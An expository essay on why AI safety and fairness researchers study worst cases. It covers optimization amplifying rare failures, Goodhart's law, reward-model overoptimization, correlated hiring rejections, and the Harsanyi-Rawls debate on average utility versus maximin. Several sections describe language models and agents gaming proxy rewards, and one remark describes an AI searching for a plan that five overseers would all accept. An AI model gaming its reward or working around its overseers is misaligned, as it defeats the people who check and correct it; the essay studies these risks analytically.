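AI safety and fairness researchers argue for studying the worst case because they reject the assumption in ordinary testing that failures are random and independent. In AI safety, the argument is that a system searching for high-scoring options can make a very rare failure almost certain. In fairness research, it is that separate systems often fail the same people.

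### How search changes the odds

Suppose one of a million options is disastrous. Someone who tries 1,000 of them at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the disastrous option scores highest, a program that ranks all million and picks the one with the highest score will always choose it.

In *Optimization Amplifies*, the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant considers a million random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A number picked at random exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of the million almost always exceeds 4. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4.)

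Search also magnifies small mistakes in the target. In Garrabrant's second example, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a program picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers to choose from, it picks one from the upper end about 51% of the time. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 only lowers that to about 49%. With a million numbers, the same change makes the program almost always pick a number very close to 0 instead of one very close to 1.

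Garrabrant stresses that this applies to any optimization. Unlike the first reason on Shlegeris's list in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, it doesn't require an enemy, but the score must favour the bad option. If the ranking is unrelated to disaster, the program will choose the disastrous option once in a million runs, the same rate as a random draw.

### Goodhart's law

The usual reason to expect scores to favour bad options is Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

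| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors | The top scorer in a noisy exam is usually less able than the mark suggests |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | A teacher alters pupils' marks |
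| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones (a story that may be legend) |

Regressional errors are unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but they may only cause disappointment. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normal with mean zero, then

E[true value | score = s] = s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

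With equal variances, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. A higher score still means a better option.

The result changes when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimizing a measure depends critically on how often the gap between measure and goal is extreme. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values, further optimization first becomes useless and then lowers the expected result, because the options with the top scores are mostly those with the largest errors. The case for worst-case reasoning therefore depends partly on how the errors in a particular measure are distributed, which engineers can sometimes study.

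### Leaving something out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an objective omits something people value. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. A robot receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and keeps improving those.

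Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers find well-being hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality. The figures below use an invented starting point and assume no attribute can fall below zero.

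| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout, but total value rises only at first and then falls below where it began. A short trial would therefore have made the objective look good.

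Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing any objective that omits an attribute eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. In the table, the floor of zero limits the loss. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) found conditions under which even an objective that includes every attribute leads to a partial catastrophe if it gets the trade-offs between them wrong.

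Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged, so that any gain in its score can be a real gain. The second is for people to keep updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time, which requires the robot to change the world slowly enough for them to react. The second remedy fails under a strict worst-case assumption. A robot might sacrifice a vast amount of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, so the best guaranteed result is a gain of zero, from switching it off immediately. To guarantee anything better, they had to assume that the robot doesn't waste resources.

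*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the argument to very capable agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. Its example is an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent acts at random, it will probably never write a change that the grid's operators accept, so it can do little damage. A superintelligent agent that maximises a slightly wrong objective could do far more damage. Under the paper's conditions, specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information, but limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The theorem assumes an agent that fully maximises its objective, so Quintin Pope's objection to the security mindset, that training rarely produces such agents, applies here too.

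### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of what happens when developers optimize a language model too far against its reward model. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized GPT-3-series language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

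The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy liked best. For this method the gold score followed

R(d) = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized behaviour has moved from the original. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

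Proxies that were larger or trained on more data withstood more optimization. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, because the optimized answers were unlike those the proxy had learned from. Their language models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model and measured how the safe amount of optimization depends on the proxy's training data. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the gain in true reward is at most

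σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the data, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise this limit and may do harm. The logarithm grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √(log M) by a factor of only 1.4.

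For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best reward achieved, and log M accounted for 99.0%. These fits are too close to show which formula is right, but they do rule out growth in proportion to the amount of data. Tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. Because a gold model is a stand-in for people, neither study measured the gap between a reward model and what people want.

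Recent experiments on newer kinds of system show similar divergences. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero. The proxy rewarded surface features of the text, so the result shows what can happen with a poor proxy, but not how common such proxies are. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that optimizing the visible reward did not improve agents' performance on a hidden safety measure, and sometimes worsened it.

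These experiments support the claim that optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. They are weaker evidence about catastrophe, because they mostly recorded wasted effort or a falling average, and none tested whether a search would find a one-in-a-million disaster.

### The same people each time

Fairness researchers have a different reason to doubt that failures are independent. If five systems each reject 10% of people independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is

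0.1⁵ = 1 in 100,000.

If five systems each reject 10% of people independently, one person in 100,000 is rejected by all five. If the systems all reject the same people, it is one in ten. The average person gets half a rejection in both cases, so an auditor who checked the systems one at a time would find no difference. Crenshaw's work on intersectionality describes a similar problem within a single institution, where separate statistics for race and sex can hide harm to Black women.

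Systems may make the same decisions because employers buy them from the same company or because developers train them on the same data. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) warns that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of a market, even if it is more accurate on each case. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, with larger effects for individuals than for groups. Building systems on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted the model.

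*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 data sets, it found cases that every available system got wrong. When one system improved, it did so mostly on cases that another system already got right. Improvements in average performance therefore did little for people whom every system had failed.

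The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used the screening company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend for or against them. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications on average, which usually meant rejection.

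Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failure, the figure would be about 0.02%. This calculation ignores differences between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues' own comparison also found more people rejected from every position than chance would produce. Some of the overlap in rejections arose because several companies shared the same model in 42 cases, and because pymetrics stored people's game results and reused them for later applications.

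Bommasani and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. They take this as a sign that algorithms have created a new pattern of correlated rejections. However, such studies use invented applications that are deliberately similar in quality, which makes it less likely that the same applicants will be rejected everywhere. Real applicants might face correlated rejections from human recruiters too.

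The race figures show how an overall average can conceal disparities in individual positions. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants' applications and 58.3% of white applicants', a ratio of 0.90. This is above 0.8, the level below which US guidelines treat a ratio as a warning sign. But the guidelines apply to each position separately, and 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to these positions.

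These figures don't show that the rejections were mistakes, because Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict performance at work. Some applicants may have been unsuited to every job they tried. Yet in a simulation where everyone applied for every position, each applicant received at least one recommendation. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm raises the risk of complete exclusion, partly because companies have many places to fill. If they all want the same candidates, most will have to go further down the list.

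Shared bias can also do more damage than scattered bias of the same average size. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites a large study in which discrimination against Black applicants varied widely between employers. An applicant can sometimes get around uneven bias by applying elsewhere, but that becomes harder if every employer uses language models with the same biases. The paper found that correlated biases in these models lead to unequal rates of complete exclusion.

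### Structural injustice

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) how people can suffer such harm without anyone intending it. In her account, structural injustice occurs when social processes put large groups at systematic risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Most participants in these processes follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims.

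Young's main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Homes near her job cost too much, so she spends her savings on a car and looks for a home further away. She finds one, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. Each decision is legal and fairly normal, yet she faces homelessness.

Sandy's problem comes from social processes that many people contribute to, rather than from one person's wrongdoing. Young distinguishes liability for a past harm, which falls on whoever caused it, from a shared responsibility to change the processes that produce such harms. Everyone who contributes to those processes has some of this responsibility, though people with more power can do more. This matters for AI because a developer can truthfully say that its own system has an ordinary error rate, even though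 its users face the combined effect of many such systems.

### Health cost and health need

A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues illustrates both arguments. It examined an algorithm that US health providers used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The designers had trained it to predict each patient's future healthcare costs as a substitute for future health needs. As *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains, providers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The study estimated that correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of the people selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures cited in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*.

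The algorithm could have predicted costs perfectly and still produced this result. Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending for a patient with good access to care and $1,500 for one with poor access. If the programme accepts anyone with predicted costs of at least $9,000, the first patient qualifies with five illnesses and the second needs six.

Optimization explains part of the harm. Training reinforced whatever predicted cost, including signs of good access to care, and the programme then selected the patients with the highest scores. Selecting only the highest scorers enlarges a modest difference between groups. Suppose two equally ill groups have normally distributed scores, but one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that accepts 50% of the higher-scoring group accepts 31% of the lower-scoring one. A cutoff that accepts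 only 3% of the higher-scoring group accepts about 0.9% of the lower-scoring one, so the ratio of their acceptance rates rises from 1.6 to about 3.5.

The errors fell on Black patients because of structural disadvantage. They had already received less care, so no one had to search for a way to exclude them. Another company that trained a system on the same bills would probably have made the same mistake, so using several suppliers would not have protected these patients.

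According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate, but warned that they had examined only one algorithm at one medical centre. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* reports, however, that algorithms that use cost to represent need affect decisions about tens of millions of patients.

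### What would count against each argument

The argument from optimization applies only when something is searching through options. Without a search, a one-in-a-million disaster stays that rare. The argument would also weaken if researchers found that true performance kept rising as they optimized a proxy much harder, or that disastrous options scored no better on the proxy than safe ones. Gao and colleagues provide a little evidence of this kind. When they optimized a language model five times as large, the gold score, their stand-in for true performance, peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy sooner. However, they compared only two model sizes, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

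The argument from structural disadvantage depends on different systems failing the same people, though it doesn't require a search or an adversary. It would be weaker if people whom one system had failed did no worse than anyone else with the next. Overlap alone isn't enough, because if the people whom every employer rejected couldn't do any of the jobs, the pattern would be evidence of accurate screening, although a society might still owe them help.

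Remedies for optimization pressure include limiting the search or correcting its objective. For example, an agent could choose at random from the top 1% of a million options instead of taking the best. If the top-ranked option is the only disastrous one, the chance of choosing it falls from certainty to 1 in 10,000, though the agent gives up some performance. Remedies for structural disadvantage include using systems with different data and models, giving people a way to contest decisions, and changing the conditions that put them at risk.

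A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Limiting an AI's search, for example, would not help Sandy find three months' rent. Replacing a shared hiring model with five different ones could help an applicant whom the shared model always rejects, but using five different overseers gives less protection against an AI, because the AI can look for a plan that all five will accept.

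## Harsanyi and Rawls on average utility and maximin

Most policies help some people and harm others, so anyone who ranks policies needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls drew opposing conclusions from almost the same thought experiment. Harsanyi argued that a society should aim for the highest average well-being. Rawls argued that, once everyone has equal liberties and opportunities, a society should do as much as possible for its worst-off members.

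### The veil of ignorance

Rawls's original position is an imagined situation in which people must agree on the basic rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents, religion or tastes. Rawls called this lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. It stops people from designing rules that favour themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought that John Locke's version of the social contract needed a veil because Locke's parties knew their own positions, so propertied men could use their bargaining power to obtain a state in which only they could vote.

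Harsanyi had used the same idea in the 1950s, without the name. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, finds it earlier still, in a 1945 paper by the economist William Vickrey. Harsanyi assumed that a person behind the veil has the same chance, 1/n, of becoming each of the society's n members. If uᵢ is the utility of member i, a number for how much that life is worth to the person living it, then the chooser's expected utility is

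(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ,

which is simply the average. A rational chooser who wants the highest expected utility will therefore pick the society with the highest average.

Harsanyi knew that people don't normally choose this way. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a rich man who prefers capitalism to socialism because he would be poorer under socialism. That is a personal preference, and it becomes a moral judgement only if he tries to choose as though he might turn out to be anybody.

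### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace Harsanyi's theory to two papers. The 1953 paper sketches the argument from the veil in a few lines. The 1955 paper contains a second argument, the aggregation theorem, which doesn't need a veil. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises for a fixed population:

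1. The ranking of risky prospects by how good they are for each person obeys expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall obeys it too.
3. If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that, with a suitable choice of utility scales, the overall value of a prospect is the sum of everyone's expected utility:

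V = the sum, over all people i and outcomes x, of p(x) × uᵢ(x),

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. Suppose a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. Now suppose instead that the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of her apple either way, and Bob has a 50% chance of his strawberry. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by premise 3 they are equally good overall. If two coconuts have a value of zero, then

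½ × V(both get fruit they like) = ½ × V(only Ann does) + ½ × V(only Bob does).

Doubling each side shows that the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each.

An egalitarian, who thinks equality matters in itself, will reject premise 3. They will prefer the toss that gives Ann and Bob the same result, because it always leaves them equal and the toss that picks a winner never does. The economist Peter Diamond objected to premise 2 in 1967. Suppose two equally ill people need a treatment that only one can have. If giving it to either is equally good, expected utility theory implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to one of them, but many people think the toss is fairer.

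The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accept the mathematics for the sake of argument but deny that it supports utilitarianism, which adds up well-being. The theorem adds up utilities, which are derived from rankings of risks and could be on a different scale from well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 when two people have 5 units of well-being each and about 3.2 when one has 10 and the other has 0, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Greaves replies that nobody had a precise scale for well-being before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was entitled to use it.

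Even if Sen and Weymark are right, the theorem makes the right attitude to inequality match the right attitude to risk, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out. If people should be cautious when gambling with their own well-being, then society should give extra weight to the worse off, to the same degree.

### Rawls's case for maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose two principles. The first guarantees equal basic liberties and takes priority over the second. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and includes the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

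Rawls refused to give people behind the veil equal chances of each position, because they have no evidence about the odds. He wanted them to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He didn't recommend this rule for ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his three conditions for using it:

- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
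- The option that maximin selects guarantees an acceptable result, so the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
- The other options could lead to results the chooser couldn't accept.

Rawls thought the original position met all three conditions for using maximin. A society that maximises average utility might restrict a minority's religion if everyone else gained enough, and a believer wouldn't risk that for a chance of a higher income. The choice is also permanent, so nobody can choose again after a bad result. He later wrote that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role, which brings his argument closer to the ordinary case for insurance, where a homeowner has good reason to insure even if they know the odds of a fire.

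A utilitarian can reply that losing one's liberty would greatly lower a person's utility, so the average already counts it. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls answers that people would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on "uncertain and speculative actuarial calculations". This is a good argument for guaranteeing liberties and a decent minimum income, but a much weaker one for the difference principle. A society that guaranteed those liberties and that income, and then maximised average utility, would have no intolerable positions, so Rawls's last condition would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he relied on other arguments for the difference principle.

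### Harsanyi's counterexamples

Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. He imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin forbids it, however unlikely a crash is. Expected utility theory instead weights each outcome by its probability. If the New York job has a utility of 20, the Chicago job 100 and death minus one million, taking the Chicago job has the higher expected utility as long as the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 12,500.

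His other examples concern justice. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another case, a society can spend its surplus on teaching higher mathematics to someone with exceptional ability or on training that would slightly help a severely disabled person. The difference principle requires the training, even if its cost would deprive many other people of higher education. Arrow adds the example of medical procedures that barely keep some people alive and cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty.

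Rawls anticipated this kind of objection. He admits it seems strange that whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars should depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. But he answers that real institutions don't offer such choices, because with equal liberties and open access to jobs, the better-off gain only in ways that also help the worst-off. Arrow finds this implausible, since a government can easily cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He adds that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and average utility would recommend the same policies, so the dispute wouldn't matter in practice.

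In a 1974 reply, which Harsanyi quotes, Rawls wrote that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meaning that it applies to a society's basic institutions, not to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi answered that the examples are easy to enlarge. A health service must decide whether to give priority to hundreds of thousands of patients who would benefit most or to those who are most hopelessly ill, and he asked how many people it takes for morality to change. This is a little unfair to Rawls, because his distinction concerns institutions more than numbers, and just institutions could let doctors follow other rules. But a national health budget is an institutional matter, so the counterexample still applies there.

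### The worst state and the worst-off person

In the same reply, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls warned that the maximin equity criterion and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he set out to defend the criterion without using the rule. The rule concerns the worst state of the world that could follow from a decision, while the criterion concerns the worst-off person in a society and applies even when nothing is uncertain.

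The two can conflict. Suppose a landowner and a labourer must choose between two ways of running a farm, and good and bad harvests are equally likely. The table gives their utilities, with the landowner's first.

| Arrangement | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8 and 8 | 1 and 1 |
| Fixed wage | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 |

Someone who judges each state by its average and applies the choice rule will prefer the fixed wage, because its worst state averages 4.5, compared with 1 under equal shares. Someone who applies the equity criterion to people's expected utilities will prefer equal shares, because the worst-off person then expects 4.5 instead of 2.

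Harsanyi's examples prove less once maximin as a choice rule is distinguished from maximin as an equity criterion. The Chicago flight counts against the choice rule but has no bearing on how much a society owes its poorest members. The pneumonia case counts against the equity criterion. The rule and the criterion are easy to confuse because someone behind the veil of ignorance might become anybody, so the worst-off person's life is the worst possible outcome.

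### From the average to the minimum

Suppose there are two societies of four people. In North their utilities are 10, 10, 10 and 2, and in South they are 6, 6, 6 and 3. North has the higher average (8 against 5.25), and South has the higher minimum (3 against 2).

The power mean connects these two ways of judging. For positive utilities and an exponent r other than zero, it is

M(r) = [(u₁ʳ + u₂ʳ + … + uₙʳ) / n]^(1/r).

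With r = 1, this is the ordinary average. Lowering r gives low utilities more influence, and the result approaches the minimum as r goes to negative infinity. At r = −1, North scores 4 / (3/10 + 1/2) = 5.0 and South scores 4 / (3/6 + 1/3) = 4.8.

| Exponent r | North | South | Preferred society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 5.25 | North |
| −1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | North |
| −2 | 3.8 | 4.5 | South |
| −10 | 2.3 | 3.4 | South |
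| Limit as r falls | 2 | 3 | South |

The preference switches at an exponent of about −1.16. Average utility and maximin are therefore two settings of the same kind of rule, with many others in between.

Arrow used essentially this formula to argue that maximin is a limiting case of average utility. A lower exponent represents a chooser behind the veil who is more averse to risk. With an exponent of −2, the chooser would accept a guaranteed utility of 3.8 in place of an equal chance of each position in North, though those positions average 8. Maximin requires unlimited risk aversion, which matters most when few people are badly off. If each society had 99 people at its higher level instead of three, a chooser with an exponent of −2 would prefer North again, by 9.0 to 5.9, but maximin would still rank South higher.

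Rawls thought caution was reasonable for his choosers because they make a single, permanent choice with so much at stake, not because they are timid by nature. He also objected that average utility assumes people have no aversion to risk. Arrow calls this an error, because Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles and so already include that aversion. But Rawls had said that he was using an older notion of utility, which measures satisfaction without reference to risk, so each is right about the notion he had in mind.

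### What Rawls wanted to compare

Rawls would not have accepted utilities as the numbers to compare. The difference principle concerns primary goods, which people need whatever their aims in life. These include rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. Arrow illustrates this with one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs. If they have the same income, Rawls counts them as equally well off, so nobody gets more for having expensive tastes.

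The same rule seems harsh to someone with haemophilia who, in 1973, needed about $4,000 of treatment a year to be roughly as safe as other people. Rawls could add health to the list, but he would then have to decide how to weigh health against money, which again raises the problem of comparing utilities. Arrow concedes that maximin has one practical advantage, which is that it only requires judging who is worse off than whom, while an average also requires comparing the sizes of people's gains and losses.

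Judging societies by primary goods can also favour a different society than judging them by well-being. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, builds an economic model in which utilitarianism gives every member of society more well-being than Rawls's principles do, provided that people's productive abilities differ enough. This is possible only because Rawls's principles don't maximise the well-being of the worst-off person.

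### Prioritarianism

Between average utility and maximin lies prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A prioritarian adds up

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where wᵢ is person i's well-being and g is a function that rises less and less steeply. If g is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else from 4 to 9. Unlike maximin, prioritarianism gives everyone's gains some weight, so an enormous benefit to others can outweigh a tiny loss to the worst-off. A prioritarian also has no reason to level down, since making a better-off person worse off lowers the sum. If the numbers for North and South measure well-being, every power mean with an exponent below 1 ranks the two societies as some prioritarian would.

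The view doesn't specify how fast g should flatten. With the square root, North still scores higher, 10.9 to 9.1. Risk also poses a problem for prioritarians. Suppose one person can have either 4 units of well-being for certain or a 50% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, and nobody else is affected. The gamble has higher expected well-being, 5 to 4, but the square-root rule scores it 1.6 and the safe option 2. If expected well-being measures what is good for a person, the prioritarian must reject the option that is better for the only person involved. Prioritarians can avoid this by rejecting Harsanyi's third premise for risky prospects, or by holding that caution is also right from the person's own point of view.

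Lara Buchak reaches another middle position from behind the veil. As Chung describes it, her choosers accept equal probabilities but give extra weight to worse outcomes, which results in a rule that weights people by their rank in society instead of their absolute level. For the two societies of four, such a rule selects South once the worst-off person has more than 80% of the total weight.

### A disagreement about morality

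These results make it doubtful that decision theory alone can settle the matter. Chung lists several assumptions that affect what people would choose behind the veil, including what they know about probabilities, how they feel about risk and which goods they are distributing. H. Orri Stefánsson, whose work Chung discusses, suggests that the argument is too sensitive to these assumptions to be used to choose between the main theories.

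Michael Moehler reads the dispute as a moral one in which Harsanyi and Rawls were modelling different ideals, so neither refuted the other. Harsanyi had presented his theory as following from rational choice and a few weak moral assumptions. Moehler (2013), in *Contractarian ethics and Harsanyi’s two justifications of utilitarianism*, argues that the requirement to judge impersonally is a strong assumption, and that it generally conflicts with what is rational for an individual. On this reading, Harsanyi's equal probabilities express the ideal that everyone's interests count equally, while Rawls's refusal to gamble expresses the ideal that each person must be able to accept the society they live in. This seems right about the foundations, but Harsanyi's counterexamples still matter because people can test a moral ideal against its consequences.

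### Experiments with the veil

In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began running experiments in which people chose behind something like a veil of ignorance. They gave groups of five students four rules for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. Each group had to try to agree unanimously on a rule, and its members were then paid according to an income class drawn at random. In the results collected in their 1992 book *Choosing Justice*, more than three-quarters of the groups chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, about one in eight chose the average alone, and almost none chose to maximise the lowest income.

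This is evidence that people who don't know their position want a safety net, but not the highest possible one. It is weaker evidence against Rawls, because the students risked only modest sums of money and none of the rules could lead to an unacceptable result. His maximin argument also gives little support for choosing the difference principle over the rule that was popular with the students.

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Some participants first said what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma. They made more utilitarian choices than people who hadn't done this exercise. The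 researchers found the same effect in other cases, including a medical dilemma and a real donation to either a more or a less effective charity. They found that neither anchoring on an earlier answer, nor thinking about probabilities, nor taking other people's perspectives in general could explain the effect.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take these findings as further support for consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. The inference is weak because the experimenters gave participants equal chances. That is Harsanyi's version of the veil, in which pushing the man raises the chance of survival from one in six to five in six. The experiments therefore show what people choose once they accept equal probabilities, but Rawls objected to using those probabilities at all.

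Experiments are better suited to testing whether the veil reduces self-interest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked 414 people, and then another 1,276, who should get a scarce ventilator. Older participants tended to oppose favouring younger patients, but when asked to choose as if they did not know whether they were younger or older, they came to support it and the self-serving bias disappeared. The result shows that the veil can make people more impartial, but an impartial choice could still be unfair to older patients. Someone who believes that every patient has an equal claim to treatment would object to the policy however many people chose it.

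## Average utility and maximin in AI fairness and AI safety

Harsanyi and Rawls argued about societies, but engineers can use either of their rules to train an AI system. If the loss on a person's case measures how badly that person fares, empirical risk minimization, which minimizes the average loss, is a utilitarian rule. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) compares this rule with two versions of maximin.

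| Rule | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The average loss over everyone |
| Individual maximin | The highest loss of any one person |
| Group maximin | The average loss of the worst-off group |

Most research on "minimax fairness" applies minimax to groups rather than individuals, an approach Rigobon describes as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. A group whose members all have a loss of 0.1 scores the same as one in which a tenth of the members have a loss of 1 and the rest have none. Applying minimax to individuals would protect that tenth, but a single mislabelled record could then determine the whole model. In Rigobon's experiments, more complex models could improve both the average and the worst individual result.

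Rawls meant his difference principle for a society's basic institutions, and it isn't clear that an AI system counts as one. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute over whether private companies are basic institutions. If only legally coercive institutions count, a court's bail algorithm might qualify but a company's hiring model would not.

### Welfare functions in training

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, proposed a way to build welfare into training. The designer first decides how much benefit b each person gets from a prediction, given the outcome they deserve. Training then solves

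minimise the average loss, subject to (b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α) / n ≥ τ.

Here τ is the lowest acceptable level of average utility, and α lies between 0 and 1, so extra benefit counts for less when a person already has a lot. As with the power mean, a lower exponent means more risk aversion, and maximin is the limiting case.

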